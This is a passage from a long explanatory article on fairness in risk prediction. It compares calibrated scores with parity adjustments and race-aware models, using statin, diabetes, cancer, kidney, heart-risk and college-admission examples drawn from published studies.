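At 7.5%, recalibration almost eliminated the average error, though the spread in false negative rates rose from 2.0 to 3.8 points. A wider spread does not necessarily mean that anyone got worse treatment. At 20%, however, recalibration made calibration worse for some groups. Among Black men, a displayed risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% after it. The team suspects that it had too few high-risk patients to estimate the curves well, and it advises against recalibrating by group when the score is already accurate enough at the risk level that matters.

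### What the doctor adds to the score

The model's inputs leave out much that a doctor knows. Suppose a patient's risk given those inputs is 5%. The doctor learns that the patient's father and brother both had heart attacks young, and believes such a history doubles the odds. Odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, which is a risk of 9.5%, so the doctor recommends a statin.

Now suppose a parity adjustment makes the display show 3%. The doctor reasons in the same way, turns odds of 3 to 97 into 6 to 97, and arrives at 5.8%. That is below the cut-off, so the patient may go home without the drug. The doctor's knowledge and reasoning were correct, but the starting figure was wrong. The main practical argument for leaving scores unadjusted is that people who combine a score with their own knowledge need to know what the score means.

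The example assumes that family history doubles the odds for people with this patient's score. If the father and brother had inherited high cholesterol and the patient has it too, the score already reflects part of that risk, and a doctor who doubled the odds would count that part twice, even if the score were accurate.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that calibration gives someone who acts on a score. The first, "no surprises", is that if users take the score at face value, their average losses will match what they expected. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of acting on the score alone would serve them better. Both hold however the user weighs benefits and harms, so the same calibrated score can serve a patient who hates taking pills and one who doesn't mind.

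The guarantees cover only people who rely on the score alone, so they don't ensure that a doctor will combine it correctly with a patient's family history. They hold even for an uninformative score that gives everyone the average risk.

### Changes that a doctor can undo

An altered score can contain as much information as the original. If the clinic knows that the display shows 3% whenever the real risk is 5%, it can print a conversion table. The doctor then looks up the real risk, applies the family history and gets 9.5% again.

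*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds, gives an example in which such a conversion is exact. In one group 88% of people have the outcome, and in the other 12%. A measurement, such as a blood test, relates to the outcome in the same way in both groups. The most accurate score is the measurement plus a fixed amount for the first group, or minus that amount for the second. If the amount is left out, the score satisfies equalized odds, and anyone who knows a person's group can put it back. But a reader who doesn't know it was left out could be badly misled, because two people with an adjusted score of zero, one from each group, have risks of 88% and 12%.

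Adjusting the Stanford statin model probably hid more information than it destroyed. The adjusted model ranked patients almost as well as before, so a doctor with a good enough conversion table could have recovered most of the hidden information.

A doctor who reverses the adjustment also removes the parity, because decisions and error rates return to what they would have been with the unadjusted score. If the adjustment differs by group, the doctor must also look up the patient's race or sex to reverse it. A doctor who doesn't reverse it is working from a wrong number. The adjustment can equalize treatment only if doctors accept the displayed score as it is, but the main reason for involving doctors is that they don't simply follow the score.

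Pleiss and colleagues warn that even a calibrated score won't stop a biased user from treating groups differently. If doctors routinely discounted women's risk, a score that overstated that risk might offset the bias. But someone would first have to measure the bias, and the altered score would mislead every doctor who wasn't biased in that way.

### Equalizing the flags without changing the score

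Hardt and colleagues' method leaves the score that a doctor reads unchanged and alters the rule that turns it into a flag. For each group, the analyst plots the share of true cases flagged against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. If the two groups' curves cross, the analyst can choose a cut-off for each group that makes both error rates equal across the groups.

Often the curves meet only where the rule flags everyone or no one, or at some other useless point. The method then gives a group two cut-offs and flags everyone above the higher one, no one below the lower one, and a random share of the people in between. Randomizing can worsen the error rates for a group with better predictions, but it can't improve the predictions for the other group, so whichever group has the worse predictions at that point limits the best available combination of error rates.

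In the earlier example of groups A and B, everyone scores either 70% or 10%. To equalize both error rates, the agency could flag 390 of the 500 people in group A who score 70%, chosen at random. In group B it would flag all 200 people who score 70% and about 102 of the 800 who score 10%. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 19.5% and a false negative rate of about 32%. If the flag led to treatment, 110 people with a 70% risk would go untreated, and 77 of them would have the outcome. Of the 102 people treated at a 10% risk, about 10 would have had the outcome without treatment.

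Most doctors would find that hard to defend to a patient. But the scores would at least still exist, and doctors who could see them would probably override many of the flags.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that the best possible rule satisfying equalized odds needs only the most accurate unadjusted score and the person's group, which supports leaving the score alone. Once someone knows a person's true risk and group, the other inputs add no information about the outcome. A rule that uses those inputs could instead draw them at random from people with the same risk and group, and its error rates would not change. If the score is nearly as accurate as possible, the resulting rule is nearly the best. An institution that wants equal error rates can therefore impose them on its decisions and still show the doctor the unadjusted probability.

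### Changes that nobody can undo

Pleiss and colleagues' method does alter the score, because it gives randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group that group's average score. The share of the group who need this flat score is the gap in errors between the two groups, divided by how much the better-predicted group's error would rise if all its members got the flat score. In the worked example, people with the outcome score on average 37.5 points too low in group A and 51.8 points too low in group B. Giving everyone in group A the flat score of 40% would leave those with the outcome 60 points too low. The share is therefore (51.8 − 37.5)/(60 − 37.5), or 64%, as reported earlier.

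About 318 people whose real risk is 70% and 318 whose real risk is 10% would then all show 40%. The score would still be calibrated, since 40% of these people will have the outcome. But if one of them has the family history that doubles the odds, the doctor will calculate a risk of 57%, when the right answer is 82% for someone who started at 70% and 18% for someone who started at 10%. No conversion table can correct this, because both groups show the same score.

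Calibration and information are therefore different things. The equalized-odds statin model lost its calibration but ranked patients almost as well as before, while Pleiss and colleagues' method keeps calibration but destroys information. Merging people with different risks into one block, as in the COMPAS experiment, does the same. Gopalan and colleagues show that some common methods of recalibrating scores afterward, which change the scores but keep their order, do about as well for every user at once as the best order-preserving correction. But any correction that uses only the score must give the same corrected score to two patients who started with the same one.

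Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, as would any calibrated alternative, and it places the burden on a random subset of that group. They expect most practitioners to object to withholding predictions at random, especially in health care.

Experiments by Pleiss and colleagues give little reason to accept that loss. In income data, equalizing the error for women and men with high incomes widened the gap in error between women and men without high incomes. The method did little harm only in a set of 906 patients tested for heart disease, where the researchers compared middle-aged and older adults and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' weighted errors were already almost equal, so there was little to change.

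### Who relies on the number

Whether an uncalibrated score is unfair may depend on who uses it. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, compare two cases. In the first, Ann and Bob get film recommendations from a service they trust, each with a score for how likely they are to enjoy the film. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch any film with a score above 50%. The scores are accurate for women but not for men, and Bob doesn't know this.

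If the real chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Ann gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. Suppose Bob's score shows 50% when his real chance is 70%. He skips every film with a real chance between 50% and 70%, and gains only 0.21. Loi and Heitz argue that such a service discriminates against men, because it leaves them worse off for being men. Equal error rates would not be enough to protect Bob. Suppose men and women watched equally many films they should have skipped, but the men's films had a 10% chance of pleasing them and the women's had a 40% chance. On average, a man would lose 0.8 per mistake and a woman 0.2.

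Distorting a score harms a user only if it moves the score across that user's cut-off, and cut-offs differ from person to person. Someone with a good book at hand, for example, might want a 75% chance of enjoying a film before starting it.

The second case is a judge who decides on parole using a label of "high risk" or "low risk". Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person who would not reoffend but stays in prison. If the labels satisfy equalized odds, people who would not reoffend suffer the same average harm in both groups, even though "high risk" means a different level of risk in each. Loi and Heitz conclude that the lack of calibration does not discriminate in this case. They add that the judge may still need calibrated scores to get good results overall.

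That conclusion depends on how one counts the harm. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that if harm is averaged over everyone in a group, equal error rates don't mean equal harm when base rates differ. The example also doesn't test the argument about the doctor's own knowledge, because the label alone determines the judge's decision.

Statin prescribing is much closer to the film case. The patient bears the consequences, relies on the risk score and has personal reasons for wanting more or less treatment. The patient also trusts the doctor's advice, and a doctor who passes on a distorted risk misinforms the patient even if errors are perfectly balanced across the clinic.

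### Does parity help patients?

The older evidence suggests that altering scores usually would not make patients in the disadvantaged group healthier, though a doctor might accept a less meaningful score if it did. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models on 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and patient attribute, penalizing differences between groups' scores to varying degrees. The penalties worsened several measures of performance within groups in almost all of the combinations.

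The 2022 paper by Pfohl and colleagues measured net benefit, which is not quite the same as performance, and found that training for parity typically brought no gain there either. Net benefit is the share of patients who are treated and would have had the outcome, minus the share who are treated and would not have, with the second share multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the cut-off for treatment. At a cut-off of 7.5%, each unneeded treatment cancels about 8% of the benefit of a needed one. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* interprets the paper as advice to train normally and adjust the cut-offs afterwards. These two papers and the statin study all come from overlapping teams at Stanford, so they are not three independent confirmations, and the methods they test are now several years old.

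In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain why equal performance across groups is a poor goal. They work out how the best possible predictor would behave under different assumptions about why groups differ, and find that it doesn't guarantee equal performance under any of them. Even with unlimited representative data, error rates generally differ between groups because of the infra-marginality problem.

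They find that good prediction can bring equal error rates in one setting, where a disease produces the same signs in every group and differs only in how common it is. A score that ignores group membership then satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues' example, with base rates of 88% and 12%, fits this setting, but the score that ignores group membership is badly miscalibrated for both groups. *Designing equitable algorithms* makes a related point about leaving race out of diabetes scores.

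The 2025 paper recommends reweighting patients so that their characteristics or scores match across groups, then comparing the groups to tell a poor model from a difference in risk. This can still miss a model that is equally bad for everyone. The argument also needs representative data, in addition to the trustworthy outcomes and unlimited treatment that the 2022 paper assumes. Pfohl and colleagues say nobody should take these assumptions for granted.

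Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (*KAISEN*, July 2026) tested two repairs on simulated patients across 16 diseases, in 48 runs. They measured the largest gap between insurance groups in either the false positive rate or the share of true cases flagged. Changing the cut-offs for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 percentage points to 22. Recalibrating by group narrowed it in 19 runs and widened it in 28, although it improved calibration in 33.

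The conflict is smaller than it appears. Roy and colleagues used a search procedure that picked the cut-offs that made the gap smallest, subject to a limit on lost accuracy, so it is not surprising that the gap shrank. They did not measure whether patients would have been healthier with those cut-offs. Disease rates in the simulation also differed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 between the most and least disadvantaged groups, so even an excellent score would have left some gap.

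But part of the gap was a real fault, because Roy and colleagues had inflated some inputs for disadvantaged patients without changing their actual risk, which made the model's risk estimates for them less accurate. Recalibration can correct the average level of such scores, but it keeps the patients in each group in the same order, so it can't fix errors in how the score ranks them. A hospital that finds good calibration in every group after recalibrating therefore can't assume that the score serves every group well.

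The audit also supports Hardt and colleagues' theorem in practice. The procedure that changed the cut-offs left the recalibrated scores unchanged, so it narrowed the error gaps without making the probabilities less accurate. A hospital that wants smaller gaps can therefore get them without altering the number the doctor sees.

Roy and colleagues used only synthetic data and claim no clinical validity, so their advice on what to measure is more useful here than their percentages. For sepsis alarms, where a missed case can be fatal within hours, they would give priority to equal rates of missed cases. For predictions of death in intensive care, they would give priority to calibration, because doctors read the probability itself and use it in conversations with families. Doctors also read the probability itself when they use a statin score. Roy and colleagues also found that the worst error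 in any part of the scale averaged 34 points, about five times the average error. Similarly, the Stanford team checked calibration at 7.5% and 20% because earlier checks across the whole range had missed differences between groups.

### Does one cut-off suit every group?

Like a single cut-off for detention, the guidelines' cut-offs suit everyone only if equally risky people gain and lose about as much in every group. The Stanford team warns that such cut-offs often don't account for how social conditions affect how well treatment works. For example, patients who can't afford repeat prescriptions may get less protection from the same drug.

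*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) shows how to allow for this. At the best cut-off t, the ratio t/(1 − t) equals the harm of an unneeded treatment divided by the benefit of a needed one. Groups can differ in how much they benefit, so each can have its own cut-off. If 7.5% is right for most patients, the best cut-off is about 14% for a group with the same harm but half the benefit, and about 4% for a group with the same harm but twice the benefit.

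As with the harm of detention, this is a reason for different cut-offs but not for equal error rates. Different cut-offs could also have a perverse result, because a group that benefits less due to poor access to care would need a higher score to qualify for treatment, when it would be better to improve its care. Neither using different cut-offs nor improving care requires changing the score.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose judging a policy by how well off it leaves each group, counting both the group's existing disease and the effect of treatment. They tested this on lung cancer screening using records of 480,488 people in Britain. Choosing 5% of people at random for a scan slightly narrowed the gaps between richer and poorer areas, but it did so by making every group worse off. Screening by risk also narrowed the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups and left all of them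 better off, with the largest gain in the most deprived areas.

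## Diabetes screening: equal rates, and race as an input

About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, which can lead to heart disease, kidney disease and loss of sight. Patients who find out early can manage it better. A screening test costs money and may cost the patient some wages, so doctors advise it only for people with at least a moderate risk. But the United States could offer regular screening to every adult if that made medical sense, so testing one patient need not keep another from being tested.

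*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used a national health survey of about 18,000 adults to predict who had diabetes. The model used age, body mass index (a measure of weight for height) and race or ethnicity, and its scores were close to the actual rates in every group. The screening cut-off of 1.5% risk came from earlier research and means accepting about 67 tests to find one case. Everyone in the survey had a blood test, so the outcome did not depend only on who had seen a doctor. But the outcome also included people who already had a diagnosis and didn't need screening, so the figures are better for comparing screening rules than for forecasting how many new cases a clinic would find.

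### Two ways to equalize

| Rule | Cut-off for white patients | Cut-off for Asian patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 1.5% | 1.5% | Screens 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients; misses 1.7% of white and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes |
| Equal screening rates | About 1% | About 2.5% | Screens about 85% of each group |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | Misses 0.7% of patients with diabetes in each group |

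With the single cut-off, doctors also screen 88% of Black and 90% of Hispanic patients. To equalize the rates, they could screen the riskiest 85% of each group, the same share as they screen overall with the single cut-off. In every 1,000 white patients, they would screen about 90 more, all with a risk between 1% and 1.5%, and find about one more case. In every 1,000 Asian patients, they would screen about 80 fewer, with risks between 1.5% and 2.5%, and miss one or two cases.

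Asian patients with diabetes rarely have scores near 1.5%, so the single cut-off misses almost none of them. Its higher false negative rate for white patients could be mistaken for bias against them. Equalizing the rates would take tests away from Asian patients, a minority group with a higher risk. It would find ten more of every 1,000 white people with diabetes but miss at least six more of every 1,000 Asian people with it.

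The white patients whose diabetes was found would benefit. But doctors can't identify them in advance, so finding them means testing many others for whom the test is, on average, not worth the trouble.

### Why no group gains

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) weigh the same choice by counting a test as a loss of 1 and finding a case as a gain of 70. Testing someone with risk r is then worth 70r − 1 on average, which is +0.75 at a risk of 2.5%, zero at about 1.4% and −0.3 at 1%.

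As with detention, each group does best with a cut-off at the zero point. Equal screening rates require moving at least one group away from that point, which benefits nobody else. White patients who don't need a test gain nothing when an Asian patient gives one up. A clinic could instead keep screening 93% of Asian patients and raise the white rate to match, but that would make white patients worse off without helping Asian patients. If the clinic had a fixed number of tests, or were handing out the ride vouchers that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also discuss, giving one up could benefit someone else.

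The argument depends on the assumption that a test costs the same and a diagnosis helps as much in every group. If either differs between groups, separate cut-offs could be justified, as with detention and statins.

Equal screening rates cause a small harm. If a test costs $100 and the people affected by the policy have risks in the middle of the ranges above, it would cost about $3 per Asian patient and $1 per white patient. Someone who thinks equal rates are right in themselves might accept that. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues allow that parity can be defended as a moral rule regardless of its results, but they see little case for equal error rates if the aim is better health.

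### What a race-blind model gets wrong

The model above could treat equally risky patients alike only because race was one of its inputs. Many hospitals and medical bodies would rather leave race out, and US law makes its explicit use hard to justify in many settings. Leaving it out can distort the risk score a doctor sees much as a parity adjustment would, although it doesn't aim to equalize any statistic.

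A race-blind model that uses only age and BMI gives the same score to everyone of the same age and BMI. That score is roughly their average risk, which is too low for some groups and too high for others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. The model estimates this patient's risk at 1.15%, too low for a test to be recommended, although the actual rate among such patients is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, it estimates a risk of 1.9%, high enough for a test, although the actual risk is 1.3%. Overall, screening based on this model misses nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and includes about 9% of white patients for whom the expected drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

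Coots and colleagues added waist size, family history of diabetes, income, insurance and several other facts to the race-blind model, but the same score still corresponded to different levels of risk in different groups. Older tools show a similar pattern. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diabetes score from the Framingham study, whose participants were mostly white, overestimated risk for white people and underestimated it for Black people.

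Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found the same direction of error using the records of 477,558 patients, 94% of them white. Their diabetes model underestimated risk for Asian and Black patients when it left out ethnicity, though the omission reduced net benefit for Asian patients by only about 0.3%. Including ethnicity did not make the scores fully accurate, because every version of the model gave predictions that were too extreme in the minority groups.

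A doctor who sees the patient could try to correct a race-blind score mentally, but would have to guess the size of the correction and would start from a wrong number, as with the altered statin score.

### A cancer model with and without race

The evidence is less clear for colorectal cancer. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients of a Californian health system who had undergone surgery. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, and assumed that doctors would more closely monitor anyone with a risk above 5%.

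| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Net benefit, race left out | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, race included | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Net benefit here is a percentage of the most that any model could achieve. Without race, the model was well calibrated overall but underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients. Their calibration slope was 1.51, where 1 is ideal and a higher figure means real risk rises faster than the score. Including race lowered the slope to 1.09 and reduced the share of missed recurrences in all three minority groups. It also widened the gap in false positive rates from 6 percentage points to 18, because the model flagged far more minority patients.

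Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients. Their calibration results support that, but their net benefit results support it only for Hispanic and Asian patients. Black patients did slightly better with the race-neutral model, and Hispanic patients would have done best if doctors had watched them all closely and ignored the models. The groups were also small. About 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so one more missed case would raise their false negative rate by more than a percentage point. A separate model for each group ranked patients less accurately than the race-neutral model did, probably because the groups were so small.

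### How much the errors cost

Including race has less practical benefit than the calibration errors suggest. In the diabetes data, 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients would get the same advice with or without race in the model. Coots and colleagues estimate that, if a test costs $100, including race is worth nearly $8 per Asian patient, $1.60 per white patient and about five cents per Black or Hispanic patient, with an average of $1.50 across all patients.

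The gains are small because an error in the score changes a decision only if the cut-off lies between the score and the real risk. The loss from a wrong decision therefore can't exceed the error times the benefit of finding a case. For the 30-year-old Asian patient, the loss from missing the test is 0.4 of the cost of a test, or $40. For the 40-year-old white patient, the loss from the needless test is $9. Larger errors, like those of the equalized-odds statin model, can cause much larger losses.

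Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, made the same comparison for statins, drugs to prevent breast cancer, and lung cancer scans. At least 95% of people would get the same recommendation with or without race. For statins, including race was worth as much as two more correctly treated patients per 10,000, on top of the race-blind score's 388. The researchers assumed the existing race-based models were accurate, and made the race-blind versions by averaging over race. A new race-blind model with better inputs might come closer to the race-based one.

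The gains were larger when treatment was rationed. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, including race would increase the benefit to Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of 533. The cut-off would then be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so people wrongly refused statins would lose a lot.

### The case against asking

In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internal medicine doctor recalls having to enter a patient's race into a heart calculator as Black, white or other, which meant guessing or asking the patient. Broad racial categories are also a weakness in the data, because "Asian" covers people with very different risks. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one race-free heart equation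 overestimated risk by 39% for Korean adults and 6% for Filipino adults. Adding "Asian" as an input would correct the average but leave most of that difference in place.

A more serious objection is that a race question on a medical form may lead doctors and patients to believe that racial groups differ by nature, when the differences may come from poverty, discrimination or poor access to care. It may also deepen distrust among patients who already have reason for it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that these harms could outweigh the benefit of more accurate scores, and Coots and colleagues say that the clinical gains may not justify using race if there are important reasons against it. Both papers estimate the benefit, but neither measures the effect on beliefs or trust.

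An accurate prediction can itself do harm. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a calculator, introduced in 2007, that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It gave African American and Hispanic women lower chances, probably because race stood in for income, education and insurance. Doctors who relied on it steered more of these women towards another caesarean, which carries greater surgical risks. The calculator's developers removed race from it in 2021. Diabetes screening is different because a higher score gets an Asian patient tested, whereas a lower score on the calculator could deny a Black mother the chance to try for the safer vaginal birth.

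An accurate score can also predict too narrow an outcome. Coots and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than white women but die of it at a 40% higher rate. A score that accurately predicted who would get the disease would give many Black women lower priority for prevention and do nothing about their higher death rate.

### Kidney equations after the change

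Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product. Earlier equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025), this overstated their kidney function and delayed their care. A widely used equation from 2021 leaves race out, and the international kidney guidelines now recommend against including it in any such equation.

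The new equation's errors still differ by group. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* (2026) reports that, among British patients with the disease, the equation overestimated kidney function by 7.5 units in South Asian patients and underestimated it by 7.6 in Black patients, compared with direct measurement. But 73% of its estimates fell within 30% of the measured value, against 69% for the 2009 version. In a larger English cohort, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026) found that removing the race factor from the older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black than for white patients, but equations that used another blood marker, cystatin C, showed no evidence of a difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. A better measurement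 may therefore correct the group differences that the race factor was meant to address.

*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) found that, among Amsterdam residents, the 2009 and 2021 equations gave the same chronic kidney disease diagnosis in at least 98.9% of cases, although the 2021 equation gave noticeably lower estimates of kidney function for residents of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin.

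A lower estimate can get a Black patient referred earlier to a kidney specialist or a transplant list, but it can also reduce the same patient's dose of chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation with 340 Black patients in early drug trials. Removing the race term meant that 61% to 163% more patients, depending on the drug, would be refused it or given an adjusted dose. Since an error that helps with one decision will harm with another, it is better to make the estimate accurate and debate each cut-off separately.

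### Heart equations after the change

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, equations that leave out race, to replace the older ones behind the statin guidelines. Its developers feared that people would read a race term as a sign of genetic difference, so they offered an optional measure of neighborhood deprivation instead. Under the 2025 US blood pressure guideline, doctors use PREVENT to decide who qualifies for treatment.

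PREVENT is better calibrated than the equations it replaced. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, compared the two in 298,276 patients and found that the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's estimates were much closer to the observed rates. Mathew, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score*, found a similar improvement among US veterans. But PREVENT also uses newer data, includes kidney function and allows for deaths from other causes, so these comparisons don't show that removing race improved the scores.

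PREVENT's calibration still differs between groups. Among the veterans, its calibration slope was 1.09 overall and 1.29 for Black patients, which means it understated the risk of Black patients with high scores. Au and colleagues tested the basic version on 542,848 Californians, none of them Black, and found that it predicted 16% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure than occurred among white adults, and 18% more than occurred among Asian adults. If those errors were the same at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 10% would mean an actual risk of about 12% for a white patient and 8.5% for an Asian patient. The fuller version, which adds neighborhood deprivation and two more laboratory tests, came within 4% of the actual number of events among Asian adults but predicted 37% too few among white adults.

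Adding race to a risk score may do little to correct underestimated risk. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, found that PREVENT, which omits race, underestimated risk among Black patients, people in deprived neighborhoods and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes. Adding race and social conditions made little difference, and recalibration helped only modestly.

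Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, suggest a reason. PREVENT groups all deaths from other causes, such as cancer, overdose and injury, into one category, but the mix of causes differs between populations. They argue that simple recalibration can't correct for this, though nobody has tested whether these differences explain much of the error. They also warn that Hong and colleagues used a method that overstates the observed rate of heart disease where many people die of other causes, so part of the apparent gap may not be real.

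Some model builders have kept race as an input. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) presents a risk score for a population where 36% of Black patients and 21% of white patients had a cardiovascular event. Dropping race would have lowered a typical Black patient's score by about 3 percentage points, so the other inputs apparently capture most of the 15-point difference.

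Hong and colleagues advise health systems to check PREVENT's calibration in each group before using it, and to consider recalibrating it, especially where a fixed cut-off guides treatment. To check calibration by race, a hospital must still record its patients' race, even when the calculator no longer uses it as an input.

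## Limited places: moving the cut-off and leaving the score alone

Diabetes tests need not be rationed, but many public programs have a fixed number of places, so giving a place to one person means refusing it to someone else. Whoever runs such a program has to estimate who is most at risk and also decide who should benefit.

Several economists and computer scientists recommend that an analyst first make the score as accurate as possible, and that the program then pursue equity by choosing how far to go down each group's list. Setting the cut-offs to equalize a statistic between groups is still a parity adjustment, but it does not change the score.

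### Separating prediction from preference

*Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, makes the case for changing the cut-off rather than the score. Its example is a college that wants students who will get good grades and also values having more Black students. Suppose the college has decided to admit 100 Black students. As with detention, it does best by taking the top of each group's list, because swapping an admitted Black applicant with a predicted grade average of 3.0 for a rejected Black applicant with 3.4 raises expected grades and leaves the number at 100. A college that cared more about diversity would admit more Black applicants and fewer others, but it would want the same accurate ranking within each group.

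*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) extends this to any program with limited places. Society gives each group a weight, and the value of admitting someone is their group's weight times their expected outcome. The program admits people in order of that value until the places run out. If the last person admitted has a value of v, the cut-off for a group with weight w is v/w. For example, if v is 50%, the cut-off is 50% for a group with a weight of 1 and 40% for a group with a weight of 1.25. The weights change the cut-offs but not the prediction, so a preference for equity is no reason to build the predictor differently.

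The result still holds when the data are biased, provided the recorded outcome carries some information about the outcome that matters. The program should first predict the recorded outcome as accurately as it can, then correct the prediction for bias, which requires a reasonable idea of how large the bias is. People also have to agree on which outcome matters, and Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that often they don't. In sentencing, for example, it is debatable whether reoffending is the only outcome that matters.

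The argument so far assumes that the people who run the program share society's goals. When private firms make the decisions and some want to discriminate, Rambachan and colleagues would have regulators require full disclosure of the data, the training and the decision rule, but otherwise let firms use any input that helps prediction. They also cite theoretical work by Cowgill and Stevenson, who found that people may have good reason to ignore predictions that someone else has manipulated. An official who suspects that a score has been altered for a policy goal may stop using it.

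### The college admissions test

*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) describes how selective US colleges try to pick a first-year class that has both academic merit and diversity. The 2018 team tested its argument on this problem. Three of the team's members and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported the results in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). The data came from a national survey that followed people from eighth grade in 1988 until their mid-twenties. The team used the records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. It predicted who would finish with a grade average below 2.75, based on high school grades, test results and other facts. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students did.

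The simulated college admitted half of the students. The team compared three predictors, each time working down separate lists of Black and white students. The table shows how many Black students the college could admit if it allowed 14% of its class to fall below 2.75.

| Predictor | Black share of the class | Approximate number of Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 7% | 165 |
| Ignores race, after shifting grades and test scores so that both groups have the same averages | 11% | 260 |
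| Uses race | 19% | 450 |

The second predictor resembles a parity adjustment because it forces the inputs to look alike on average. It did better than the predictor that ignored race but worse than the one that used race to predict as accurately as possible.

This is because the same high school record predicted different college results for Black and white students. A model that ignores race has to treat the record the same way for everyone, so it ranks Black students in the wrong order. It placed some of them in the riskiest fifth of students, while the race-aware model correctly placed them in the safest tenth. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of two applicants with the same SAT score of 1,100, one from a rich suburb of Chicago and one from a poor, violent part of the city. The second has probably overcome much more to get that score, and a model without information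 about background can't account for it.

The size of the gain is harder to trust than its direction. Black students were only a tenth of the sample, so a class that is 19% Black would include 450 of the 469 Black students. Any model would then admit nearly all the same Black students, and ranking them better can make little difference. Adding race should also hardly change the ranking of white students, since they made up nine-tenths of the data. Better ranking should help more when a college admits a smaller share of its Black applicants.

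All the students had got into a four-year college, so the test also provides little evidence about applicants rejected by every college. The US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions in 2023, so an American college could not now admit applicants from separate ranked lists for each race.

### Training for accuracy first

Rambachan and colleagues show that a program does not need to build its preferences into a model's training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that doing so can make the predictions worse, even when judged by those same preferences. They studied preferences about types of error rather than about groups. For example, a doctor reading a chest X-ray would much rather raise a false alarm than miss a case of pneumonia, so engineers often train models with a heavier penalty for missed cases.

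Autor and colleagues trained one model to give pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other finding. They trained a second model without this weighting and applied the same 99-to-1 preference to its predictions afterwards. The second model did 7% better on average on the weighted penalty that the first had been trained to minimize. In all seven such comparisons, five with X-rays and two with everyday images, training without the weighting did better on average, by between 1% and 27%. The final classifications improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all on average for two of the other chest conditions.

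The reason is that the weights reduce a model's reward for learning to tell some patients apart. If the real chance of pneumonia is q, a model trained with a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases does best to report 99q/(99q + 1 − q). That is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance, so the best answers are nearly the same even though the risks differ greatly. Training without weights keeps the reward for learning the difference, and practitioners can still use the preference to set the cut-off.

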